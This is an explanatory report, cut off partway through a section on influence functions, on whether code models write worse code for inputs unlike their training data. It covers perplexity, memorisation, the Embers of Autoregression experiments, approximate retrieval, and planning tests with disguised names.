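# Do language models write code best when the input resembles their training data?

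## How code models are trained, and what resembling the training data means

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. When people use one to write programs, they often call it a code model. Developers train these models on very large collections of existing text and code, so the quality of a program may depend on how closely the request resembles something in those collections. Researchers mostly study this by keeping the task the same and changing how familiar its form is.

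*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on 80 programming tasks in Python, Brainfuck and several other languages. One task was to read two whole numbers and print their sum, which takes a single line of Python. Brainfuck, a language from 1993, has only eight one-character commands, which step along a row of memory cells, raise or lower a cell by one, loop, and read or print one character. A Brainfuck program receives "5 7" as three characters and must print 12 as a "1" and then a "2", so the programmer has to write the conversion between characters and numbers. GPT-5.4 solved all 80 tasks in Python. In Brainfuck it solved five, the best result of any model, even with a manual for the language in the prompt and up to five rounds of error messages.

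It is unclear how much of that drop comes from unfamiliarity, because Brainfuck is deliberately awkward as well as rare, and Sharma and Chopra report no human baseline that would help to separate the two. Gleam is a better test of unfamiliarity because it is an ordinary general-purpose language, and its first stable version came out in March 2024. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) translated a set of short Python exercises into Gleam and gave both versions to GPT-4o, whose training data ends in October 2023. It solved 91% of the exercises in Python and under 8% in Gleam.

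### From tokens to perplexity

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short chunks such as a common word, part of a rare word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *gpt oss*, the model card for a family of open-weight models, gives a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and a training set of trillions of tokens. In the first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. This is next-token prediction, and the measure of how badly it went is the cross-entropy loss:

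$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

$L$ is the average of minus the natural log of the probability the model gave to each token that actually occurred. Perplexity is $e^L$. Suppose a file contains the line `def add(a, b):` and the model has to predict the next line. The example below compares two possible next lines, using invented but plausible probabilities.

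| | `return a + b` | `return b + a` |
|---|---|---|
| First token | `return`: 0.80 | `return`: 0.80 |
| Second token | `a`: 0.90 | `b`: 0.05 |
| Third token | `+`: 0.90 | `+`: 0.90 |
| Fourth token | `b`: 0.95 | `a`: 0.95 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Perplexity | 1.13 | 2.33 |

A perplexity of 2.33 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as an even choice among 2.33 tokens. The two lines return the same sum for any pair of numbers, yet the loss on the second is seven times higher because of one unusual token. Loss measures how well the model predicted the code, and it reflects correctness only to the extent that correct code is also more predictable. If the model gave a minus sign a probability of 0.06 as the third token, it would assign a higher probability to the wrong line `return a - b` than to the correct `return b + a`.

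With logs to base 2, the sum over a text is also the number of bits needed to store the text with the model's help, as Greene (2026) shows in *Compression and Intelligence*. That makes about 0.7 bits for the first line above and 4.9 for the second. This is why Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats training a predictor and training a compressor as the same thing. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of 13 OpenAI models before post-training. The losses were measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that was kept out of training, according to Cotra and Denain (2026) in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 (perplexities of roughly 2.7 and 2.5), according to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and later models have gone below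 0.8.

In post-training, which follows pretraining, developers first have the model imitate good answers to requests. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a program, a computer runs tests on it, and training makes the choices that led to a pass more probable. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says that pretraining supplies knowledge and post-training gives the model access to it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss leaves out post-training, where models learn to write code on request, among other things. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss despite being almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training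 and the move to reasoning models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that among open-weight reasoning models with equal perplexity, scores on a general capability index still rose about half as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier.

### Ways for an input to be unfamiliar

A model's training distribution describes how likely any given input is in the mix of text and code its developers used to train it. Likely inputs are in-distribution and unlikely ones are out-of-distribution, with no sharp line between the two. An input can be unlikely in more than one way, so people who argue about whether models cope with "unfamiliar code" are sometimes talking about different things.

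The task itself may be rare in the training data. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, and it answered correctly. When they asked it to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, which is no harder but has no common use, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. In programming, writing a converter for a company's private file format is a rare task, unlike the common task of writing one for a standard spreadsheet format.

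A common task may also be worded unusually, or come with code that has odd names and layout. McCoy and colleagues tested something like this by having GPT-4 encode sentences in a well-known letter-shifting cipher. GPT-4 encoded 21% of ordinary sentences correctly, but only 11% of improbable ones. GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference.

Sometimes the request is ordinary but the correct output is rare. When GPT-4 had to reverse a list of words, it succeeded 97% of the time if the answer was a normal sentence and 53% if it was a jumble. McCoy and colleagues had predicted that the probability of the output would matter more than that of the input, since a model that is at all unsure of the answer will tend to produce the more probable text. In code, `return b + a` is a harmless example of a rare output. The problem is more serious when a project has a good reason to need the opposite of the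 usual convention. The models tested are long out of date, and the paper claimed only that improbable cases are harder, not impossible.

Finally, each part of a request may be common while the combination is new. Two textbook exercises are the Josephus problem, in which every k-th person is removed from a circle until one remains, and printing a number in Roman numerals. A program that prints the survivor's position in Roman numerals is probably rare in any collection of code, although anybody who can write both parts can write it. Whether such a request counts as far from the training data depends on whether one compares whole programs or their parts.

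A single test item can pair an unfamiliar input with a very familiar output. Giagnorio and colleagues give the example of a function for the volume of a cube in MoonBit, a rare language even newer than Gleam. The prompt already contains the function's first line, so the model only has to write the body, `return l * l * l`, which is also valid in Java and several other popular languages. A score on such tasks is weak evidence of how a model handles MoonBit.

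### Estimating the distance

For most leading models, nobody outside the company can check directly how far an input lies from the training data, because developers keep that data secret. Usually even less is known about the data used in post-training. Researchers therefore rely on proxies.

Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, is one proxy for similarity to the training data. If a model predicts a piece of code easily, it may have been trained on something similar. *Towards the Generalizability of Leveraging ChatGPT in APR via Self-enhancing* (2026) describes a set of such measures for cases where the training data isn't public. One of them compares perplexity with how well an ordinary file compressor does on the same text, because repetitive code gets a low perplexity whether or not the model was trained on it. Perplexity is also hard to compare between models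 since, as Mowshowitz notes, different ways of splitting text into tokens give different scores. A more serious problem is that perplexity is computed from the model's predictions, not from the training data, and a model that had learned general rules would also predict new code easily. A finding that models write low-perplexity code more accurately is therefore weak evidence that similarity to the training data is the cause.

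Researchers usually estimate how much of a programming language is in the training data by counting its public repositories on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. In July 2025, Giagnorio and colleagues counted 21.5 million for Python, 981,000 for R, 517,000 for Lua, 2,900 for Gleam and 400 for MoonBit. Sharma and Chopra counted only repositories whose owners had tagged them with the language's name. They found 684,596 for Python, about a thirtieth of the other figure, and 2,028 for Brainfuck. They argue that tagging undercounts every language by the same proportion, so the ratios between languages hold, but hobbyists who write Brainfuck for fun might tag more eagerly than people who write Python for work. The date of the count also matters, because models are trained on older data. Before March 2024, the latest known training cutoff for any model in the Gleam study, GitHub held only 560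 Gleam repositories and seven MoonBit ones.

Counts also don't measure how much training on one language helps with related ones. Lua has about half as many repositories as R, yet the four models that Giagnorio and colleagues tested did better in Lua in 11 of 12 comparisons, perhaps because Lua looks more like Python than R does. *Beyond Language Boundaries* (2025) reports supporting evidence from StarCoderBase, a model whose developers published statistics on its training data. Further training on Python alone made the model better at searching and summarizing code in rarer languages.

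When developers release the training data, researchers can search it. One method slides a window over the model's output and counts fragments that also occur in the training set, ignoring differences in spacing and comments. A more elaborate method, used in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), finds for each token the longest run of text immediately before it that also occurs in the corpus, then checks what follows that run there. Both methods miss training items that teach the same solution in different words, and both also count matches that have innocent explanations. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) lists chance matches, boilerplate and heavily duplicated text as such explanations. It counts only matches of at least 50 tokens, then excludes code, which makes that second filter unusable for studying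 code models, and finally excludes passages that occur many times.

The last common stand-in is the date a problem was written. A problem written after a model's training data ends cannot be in that data. Of the four stand-ins, this is the cleanest for ruling out copying, provided the end date is known. Giagnorio and colleagues could not find one for two of their six models. But a new problem may be an old one with a new story around it, and even an original problem may be of a familiar kind. Held-out problems therefore test for memorisation but need not be out-of-distribution. For example, the models OpenAI tested on a sample of its own code had not trained on that sample, but it probably looks much like the code they had trained on.

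### Memorisation, generalisation and test scores

Memorisation means storing particular training items so that the model can reproduce them or their solutions. Generalisation means succeeding on items that were not in the training data. They are best seen as the ends of a range, and many outputs fall in between, such as a remembered solution with its variables renamed or a standard template with one step changed. Several measures reflect this range. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) scores an output by the share of its short word sequences that match the original, and *Tracing the Representation Geometry* computes how closely a model's probabilities follow the raw statistics of its corpus. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) instead tracks the two ends separately, using loss on the training text for memorisation and unit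 tests for generalisation in code. It uses tests because matching tokens is not the same as getting the meaning right, as the table above illustrates.

Unit tests are also the basis of pass@1, the standard score for code, which is the share of problems a model solves on a single attempt. A program must pass every test to count as a solution. Because outputs vary from run to run, researchers often repeat the attempt and average the results; Giagnorio and colleagues made ten attempts per problem. The related pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts passes every test. A pass shows that the program behaves correctly on the tests, but not whether the model worked out the solution or recalled it.

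Four sets of problems come up often in this research. HumanEval has 164 tasks in which the model completes a Python function from its first line and a short description. MBPP has 974 Python exercises, many as simple as finding the volume of a cube. Both have been public and unchanged since 2021. LiveCodeBench collects programming-contest problems and keeps adding new ones with their dates, so testers can use only those that appeared after a model's training data ends. SWE-bench has 2,294 real problem reports from Python projects on GitHub, and the model must change each project's code so that its tests pass. A human-checked subset, SWE-bench Verified, is widely used, though its reference fixes are public and may well be in training data. Developers report these scores and also use them to guide training. For example, Microsoft AI (2026) tracked the reinforcement learning of its model MAI-Thinking-1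 by pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified and on hard LiveCodeBench problems from after January 2025.

Researchers interpret the resulting scores in three ways. Some expect accuracy to fall as an input moves away from the training distribution, because the loss rewards a model for assigning high probability to the training text. Others argue that predicting so much code forces a model to learn general procedures, which work even on inputs unlike any it was trained on. A third group expects the instructions, examples and surrounding code in a model's context to mainly determine which of its abilities and habits appear in its output.

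## The case that accuracy falls with distance from the training data

The simplest reason to expect worse code on unfamiliar inputs lies in the arithmetic of the training loss. During pretraining, the context $x$ is the text before a given token, and $y$ is the token that follows. Let $p(x)$ be the share of positions in the training distribution that have this context, $p(y \mid x)$ the share of those positions at which $y$ comes next, and $q(y \mid x)$ the probability the model gives to $y$. Over the whole distribution, the average cross-entropy loss is

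$$L = -\sum_x p(x) \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\ln q(y \mid x)$$

Even a perfect predictor has a loss above zero, because many contexts have several possible continuations. The minimum comes when $q$ equals $p$ in every context. Subtracting it from $L$ leaves the excess loss, which is the part that a better model could remove:

$$L - L_{\min} = \sum_x p(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

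$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities match the true ones and grows as they differ more. The argument depends on the factor $p(x)$ in front of it, which weights each context by how often it occurs. Suppose two contexts each have only one correct token, and the model gives that token a probability of 50%. The divergence is then $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, in both. If the first context fills one position in ten thousand and the second one in ten billion, the error adds about 0.00007 to the loss in the first context and a million times less in the second.

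The same calculation applies to a whole language. In July 2025 GitHub held about 7,400 Python repositories for every one in Gleam, so if repositories in the two languages are about equally long, the same error per token adds about 7,400 times less to a model's overall loss in Gleam than in Python. If a language makes up a millionth of the training text and the model's loss on it is 5 higher than it needs to be, which is a very poor result, the overall loss rises by 0.000005. By comparison, the losses of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ by about 0.08 on OpenAI's sample of its own code.

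A model has a fixed number of weights, and its developers train it for a limited time. As long as it can still improve on common Python, training will mainly adjust the weights in ways that help there. Rare contexts also provide few training examples, so the model's estimates for them would be poor even if developers weighted every context equally. If a context never occurs in the training distribution, the model's predictions for it don't affect the training loss.

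### Why the loss permits errors without requiring them

A model can therefore have an excellent loss and still do very badly on rare inputs. It won't necessarily do so, because it doesn't learn each context separately. Lecture slides on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, illustrate this with a table that would list every possible context and how often each token follows it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and contexts of 3,000 words, the table would need $50{,}000^{3000}$ rows, far more than the 176 billion weights of the model in the slides. The model therefore has to compress the table by treating similar sequences alike, which gives it sensible predictions for many sequences that never occurred. The slides, which are otherwise sceptical of language models, call this generalisation.

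In practice, a model uses the same weights for common and rare contexts. A model that has learned from JavaScript to keep track of open brackets can close them in a language it has rarely seen, even though the loss on that language contributed almost nothing to the learning. Sharing weights can also cause errors. Gleam has no `return` statement, but a model that has learned from millions of Python functions to end with one may write it in Gleam too. The derivation therefore supports a narrower prediction than it first seems to, which is that errors should be concentrated where a rare context breaks a rule that holds in common ones. A rare context that follows the common rules may cause no trouble.

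Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, presses the sceptical side of this. Højer calls a model approximately invariant if changing the input in a way that preserves its logic changes the next-token probabilities by no more than a small amount $\epsilon$:

$$V\big(q(\cdot \mid x),\; q(\cdot \mid t(x))\big) \le \epsilon$$

Here $t$ is the change, and $V$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of tokens. Developers train models to match the statistics of a corpus, which does not force $\epsilon$ to be small. Højer concludes that any consistency a model has is a by-product of regularities in its data.

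That argument is right about guarantees, but the lack of a guarantee doesn't show how large $\epsilon$ is, and Højer proposes experiments on small models without reporting any. The definition also needs adapting for code. If a user renames a variable from `total` to `x7`, a good model should change its next-token probabilities, since the program it writes now has to use `x7`, but the finished program should behave the same way.

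A theorem from the study of domain adaptation, where a system trained on one kind of data has to work on another, looks at first like the missing guarantee in the other direction. Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered classifiers that sort inputs into two groups. For a classifier $h$ trained on a source distribution $S$ and used on a target distribution $T$, they proved in essence that

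$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda$$

The $\varepsilon$ terms are error rates on the two distributions. The term $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ is the largest difference, over all pairs of allowed classifiers, between how often the two classifiers disagree on $S$ and how often they disagree on $T$. The term $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that a single allowed classifier can achieve on both distributions, so it is large when the distributions require incompatible rules.

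The theorem gives only an upper limit on error, so it doesn't prove that error grows with distance, though people sometimes cite it as proof. With a source error of 5%, a distance term of 30% and a $\lambda$ of 2%, the error on the target is at most 37%, but it could also be 5% or zero. The limit is also of little use for very flexible systems such as large neural networks. If the allowed classifiers include two that agree everywhere on familiar inputs and disagree everywhere on unfamiliar ones, the distance term is 100%, and the limit is then above 100%, which any error rate satisfies. The theorem also covers only sorting inputs into two groups, so a version for writing code would need its own proof.

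### How small errors add up over a program

Even a small loss of accuracy per token could greatly reduce the chance that a program is correct, because programs are long and one wrong token can break them. Suppose a model makes a fatal mistake on 0.1% of tokens, that mistakes are independent, and that nobody repairs them. A program of 1,000 tokens, perhaps a hundred lines, is then correct with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If an unfamiliar setting raises the error rate to 0.3%, that probability falls to 5%. For a function of 100 tokens, the same change lowers it only from 90% to 74%, so tests made of short exercises may understate how much unfamiliarity reduces accuracy on long programs.

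The assumptions leave out a lot. Many tokens have acceptable alternatives, since a function that adds two numbers can use `return a + b` or `return b + a`. Many others, such as a closing bracket, are nearly certain. Mistakes tend to cluster at a few decisions, like which algorithm to use or how to interpret an ambiguous request, and a model that gets those right may get everything else right too. A coding agent also runs its program and repairs what fails, so a mistake more often slows it down than makes it fail the task.

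Automated planning is a good test of this arithmetic because one illegal step invalidates the whole plan. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model, on puzzles about stacking blocks. The model solved 97.8% of the puzzles with three to five blocks, which take between 2 and 16 steps, but only 23.6% of 110 larger puzzles that need at least 20 steps. A constant error rate per step can't explain this drop. Even if every smaller puzzle had taken only two steps, the implied error rate would have left 64% of 40-step plans correct. Each step evidently got harder as the puzzles grew, so assuming a constant error rate overestimates the model's accuracy here.

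Results from more recent models point the other way. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models newly generated planning tasks and checked every plan with a validation program. Without tools, the models produced several valid plans of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 found one of 1,729 steps for a task about operating lifts. At an error rate of 0.3% per step, a plan that long would be valid about once in 180 attempts. One success is too little to estimate the error rate. The calculation also assumes that a model can't correct its mistakes, but a reasoning model can do so before giving its answer. The share of correct long programs therefore depends on the error rate after self-correction, which the loss on individual tokens does not measure.

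### Embers of Autoregression

The best-known experiments in favour of this view, now mostly of historical interest, are the cipher and word-reversal tests described earlier. McCoy and colleagues began with the training task and worked out what habits a next-token predictor might bring to problems where probability ought to be irrelevant. Their starting point is Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \;\propto\; P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\; P(\text{output})$$

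The first factor on the right measures how well a possible output fits the input. The second measures how common that output is, regardless of the input. Only one message fits a given ciphertext, so a perfect predictor could ignore the second factor. A real model estimates the fit imprecisely, so several candidates remain plausible, and the model tends to favor the more common ones.

In a hypothetical example, a project stores image sizes as (height, width), but (width, height) is 50 times as common in the model's training data. If the evidence the model draws from the project's code favours (height, width) by 1,000 to 1, the combined odds are 20 to 1 for that order, and the model gives the correct answer a probability of about 95%. If that evidence favours (height, width) by only 20 to 1, the model gives the wrong order, (width, height), a probability of 71%.

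McCoy and colleagues drew three predictions from this. Models should do better when the correct output is common text. They should also do better on common tasks, because more training examples make the estimate of how well an output fits the input more precise. The probability of the input should matter less often, only when the model needs a fact that it could have learned from no other input.

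McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, then added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 in the journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024). To vary probability, they took 100 sentences from a news site, made a second set by replacing some words with improbable ones of the same length, and made a third, still less probable set by shuffling the words in the second. The table gives some of GPT-4's scores.

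| What varied | Task | Common case | Rare case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Decode a cipher that shifts letters by 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Output | Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Output | Form an acronym that is a common or a rare word | 76% | 67% |
| Task | Join the first or the second letters of words | 76% | 3% |
| Task | Sort words alphabetically or in reverse | 80% | 32% |
| Task | Apply the Celsius-to-Fahrenheit formula or a similar one | 33% | 0% |
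| Input | Encode a sentence in the cipher | 21% | 11% |
| Input | Give the birthday of a famous or an obscure person | 99% | 23% |

The errors, like the scores, fit the Bayesian account. GPT-4 decoded one cipher text as saying that names were "changed" for security reasons, when the correct word was "chanted". Given a cipher it could hardly decode at all, it once answered with the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". When a model can't determine what fits the input, it produces common text, such as a famous quotation. The equivalent error in programming would be a standard textbook solution to a slightly different problem from the one the user set.

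In some of the task comparisons, the rare version may simply be harder. People, too, find it harder to sort words backwards than forwards. The ciphers are a cleaner test. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages whose letters had been shifted by one place and 76% of those shifted by three, as in Julius Caesar's cipher, but only 2% of those shifted by two. Difficulty can't explain that drop, because a shift of two is not harder than both a shift of one and a shift of three. Sorting numbers is another useful check because its two directions are closer in frequency. In a large sample of web text, "descending order" was only 1.5 times as common as "ascending order", while "alphabetical order" was about 150 times as common as "reverse alphabetical order". GPT-4 scored 80% and 82% on the two number tasks. The journal version includes an exception. Claude 3 decoded some rare shifts well, although its accuracy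 still jumped at the common shift of 13.

The effect of input probability is the most relevant of the three to this report's question, but it is also the weakest. Making the input less probable had little or no effect on most tasks, though it did matter for birthdays, which can't be worked out from a person's name. GPT-4 was not significantly worse at reversing improbable sentences, putting them into Pig Latin or forming acronyms from rare words, and it counted emoji very slightly better than letters.

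In the cipher that shifts letters by 13, encoding and decoding are the same operation because the alphabet has 26 letters. Yet GPT-4 turned gibberish into ordinary English 51% of the time and ordinary English into gibberish only 21% of the time, so it did better when the strange text was in the input. If this carries over to programming, models should handle a badly worded request for a common function more reliably than a clear request for an unusual one, and an instruction to depart from a convention least reliably of all. McCoy and colleagues tested none of this on code, but they cite separate work that found a similar weakness when models had to assume a version of Python that counts list positions from one.

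The experiments used plain prompts that didn't ask the model to work step by step. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that better prompting can raise scores a lot, but plain prompts are fair enough for a comparison under equal conditions. They also left post-training out of their analysis because they conjectured that pretraining, which is much longer, shapes a model more. That conjecture is less convincing now that developers use reinforcement learning so heavily, although the follow-up by McCoy and colleagues on o1 still found an effect of output probability.

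### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, offers a more general explanation for such results. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he describes language models as "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model uses counts from a corpus to predict each word from the few words before it, and Kambhampati estimates that GPT-3.5 does the same with about 3,000 words. He writes that such models "probabilistically reconstruct completions for the prompt word by word", which he calls approximate retrieval. Unlike a database, which returns exactly what someone stored in it, a language model recombines material from its training data, so it can produce something new but can't be relied on to repeat a complete answer from that data.

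Kambhampati accepts that this is useful, and he recommends having models propose solutions and a separate program check them. In a footnote, he extends the argument to code. Generated code isn't guaranteed to be correct, and he attributes its usefulness to interpreters that catch syntax errors and to the quality of the code on GitHub, which he considers better than general web text.

According to further ICML slides on approximate retrieval, completions come from the same distribution as the training text, and rewording the prompt doesn't change this. This is a weaker limit on ability than it sounds, because a correct program for a task nobody has set before can be ordinary Python, made of familiar loops and function calls, and so be in-distribution as text.

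Kambhampati's view has some force because his group ran a test that could have refuted it. A planner that reasons from a puzzle's rules should do equally well when the objects and actions are renamed, as conventional planning software does. A system that retrieves half-remembered solutions should do worse, because the new names no longer help it find them. GPT-4 solved about 30% of the block-stacking puzzles under their usual names, and Kambhampati reports that its performance collapsed when his group changed the names.

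Valmeekam and colleagues later repeated the test with 600 puzzles. The best conventional language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the ordinary versions, but no conventional model reached 5% on the disguised ones. Giving GPT-4 the key for translating the names back raised its score only to 10%, so the disguised names alone didn't explain the failures. But o1-preview solved 52.8% with the disguised names and 37.3% with completely random strings. The researchers described earlier models as approximate retrievers and o1 as trained to be "an approximate reasoner".

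Corrêa and colleagues have since run the same kind of test on 360 much harder tasks from eight planning domains, replacing every name with a random string.

| Model | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |

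The best conventional planner solved 234 tasks under either set of names. Familiar names still help, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens without them. Its written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure alone, including a well-known puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. With the names disguised, it solved seven fewer tasks both in those four domains (104 to 97) and in the four it never recognised (141 to 134). If it had been solving disguised tasks by recognising the domain and retrieving what it had learned, it should have lost more in the domains it never recognised.

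Kambhampati still holds a modified version of the hypothesis. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), he places approximate retrieval between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. On this account, a reasoning model's intermediate text fills the context with material that makes a plausible solution easier to predict, much as people mumble to jog their memory. He attributes progress in code and mathematics to training on many examples of correct steps, in fields where a computer can check the result. His group found that replacing a model's correct intermediate steps with irrelevant ones did not lower its score on a formal reasoning task. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects the sceptics' findings more broadly and blames one well-known set on a training quirk in obsolete models.

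The experiment on intermediate steps is good evidence that a model's written reasoning may not describe what it computes. It is much weaker evidence that the computation is retrieval, since a network could carry out a general procedure and describe it badly. In 2024, the term "approximate retrieval" implied that models would fail without the familiar names, and the models of the time did. If the term now also covers a model that solves 231 disguised planning tasks, it no longer implies much about how accuracy changes with distance from the training data.

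### Choosing a familiar technology stack

Some programmers design products around a version of this view. Orosz (2025), in *How Claude Code is built*, interviewed Boris Cherny and Sid Bidasaria, the founding engineers of Claude Code, Anthropic's terminal-based coding agent. Orosz reports that the team wanted the Claude model to write much of the product, so they picked programming tools that were "on distribution" for it. They chose TypeScript, a widely used variant of JavaScript, and React, a popular library for building user interfaces, because Claude was already very capable with both. A more exotic choice would have been "off distribution".

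Station F's *I have not written a single line of code since November* reports that Cherny now regards coding as essentially solved for codebases that resemble the models' training data, such as those written in React and TypeScript, and that he expects most mainstream codebases to reach that point within months. So he believes that familiarity still matters, but for a quickly shrinking share of codebases.

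The choice of tools was sensible whether or not the strong form of the view is true. If errors compound over long programs, even a slight advantage per token is worth having, and the team gave up little to get it. But the choice is weak evidence about the cause, because nobody built a second Claude Code in an obscure language for comparison. Popular tools also have better documentation, more mature libraries and clearer error messages, all of which would help a model that had learned general procedures. Orosz also explains "on distribution" as meaning that the model already knows how to do something, and "off distribution" as meaning that it's not good at it, so models perform better on distribution by definition, whatever they were trained on.

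Claude Code also combined familiar tools in a much less common way. Developers mostly use React for web pages, but Claude Code uses it, through a library called Ink, to draw an interface in a terminal.

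## The case that models learn procedures that carry over to unfamiliar inputs

People who think models learn general procedures expect them to handle new combinations of familiar parts well, such as Claude Code's use of a web library in a terminal. In their view, a model trained on enough code learns reusable methods for tasks like tracking a variable's value or nesting one loop inside another, because those methods are the most efficient way to predict so much text. The model can then apply them wherever they are needed, even in tasks unlike any in its training data. Familiarity would still matter for particular facts, such as the name of a function in an obscure library.

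### Why a model can't store everything

Addition is a simple example of how much storage a rule can save. There are a million ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999, and a table of their sums needs about 11 bits per entry, or 11 million bits. The method taught in school needs only the sums of two digits, with or without a carried 1. Those 200 sums take under 5 bits each, or less than 1,000 bits in total, plus an instruction to move one column left and repeat. A network with limited storage will predict its training text better if it uses the method and leaves the rest of its storage for other things. The method also gives the right answer for pairs that never occurred in training.

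How strongly this applies to real models depends on how much they can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this by training small models on random text. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, which comes to exactly 704 bits. The text contained no pattern to learn, so a model could predict a sequence better than chance only if it had stored some of it. As the researchers added sequences, the amount stored rose to a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter (network weight). A model with 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. Doubling the precision of each weight raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

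Morris and colleagues give the example of a current model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store 28.8 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens. OpenAI's recent models have gone below a loss of 0.8 on the company's held-out code. A loss of 0.8 means that each token contains about 1.15 bits that the model couldn't predict, so 520 tokens contain about 600 such bits, and the 8-billion-parameter model has room to store one of them. The comparison is crude, since the loss comes from different models and from code alone, but the gap is far too large for that to matter.

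*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier estimates of capacity of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) estimates about 0.78 from an experiment with random labels. A lower capacity strengthens the argument, because at 0.78 bits per parameter the same model would have one bit for every 2,400 tokens.

Real text is harder to study than random text because a model may predict a passage well without having stored it. A model that correctly gives the 100th power of 2, for instance, may have either calculated it or remembered it. Morris and colleagues therefore compare the model with a reference model that stands in for general knowledge of the language. They count as memorised only the bits by which the model beats the reference on a passage $x$:

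$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \log_2 \frac{\max\big(p_{\text{model}}(x),\, p_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

If the reference assigns a passage a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the model assigns it 1 in 10, the model has memorised $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits, of the passage. If the reference assigns the passage a probability at least as high as the model does, the model has memorised zero bits.

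Morris and colleagues found that models trained on web text without duplicates memorised small training sets. Once the data exceeded a model's capacity, memorisation fell and the model's loss on new text began to improve. One explanation they discuss is that a model that can't store items separately has to share information between them. They also gave models the first 32 tokens of 64-token passages and checked whether the models reproduced the rest word for word. Models trained on the largest sets completed training passages about as often as new ones, so a model can reproduce a training passage exactly by predicting well rather than by memorising it.

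A model could still have memorised the code that matters for a test score, because the capacity argument applies to the average token and benchmark problems are far from average. A 100-token solution at 1.15 bits per token takes 115 bits, so solutions to all 164 HumanEval tasks would fill less than a millionth of the 8-billion-parameter model's capacity. Popular exercises also appear many times on the web, and each extra copy increases the benefit of storing them.

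A limit on storage also doesn't ensure that the rules a model learns are fully general. A network could learn a way of adding that works up to three digits and fails on longer numbers. If longer sums are rare in the training data, that failure adds almost nothing to the loss. The compression argument convincingly shows that models need shared rules, but not how far beyond the training data those rules work.

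### Tracing answers to training documents

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tested whether two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, retrieve answers or apply procedures. They looked at which training documents most influenced each answer. Those documents should contain the answer if the model retrieves it. If the model applies a procedure instead, they should show how to work out such answers, and the same documents should influence the answers to many similar questions.

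The direct method would be to remove a document, train the model again and see how its answer changes, but nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents. Ruis and colleagues instead estimated the effect with influence functions, a technique from statistics:

$$I(x) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x)$$

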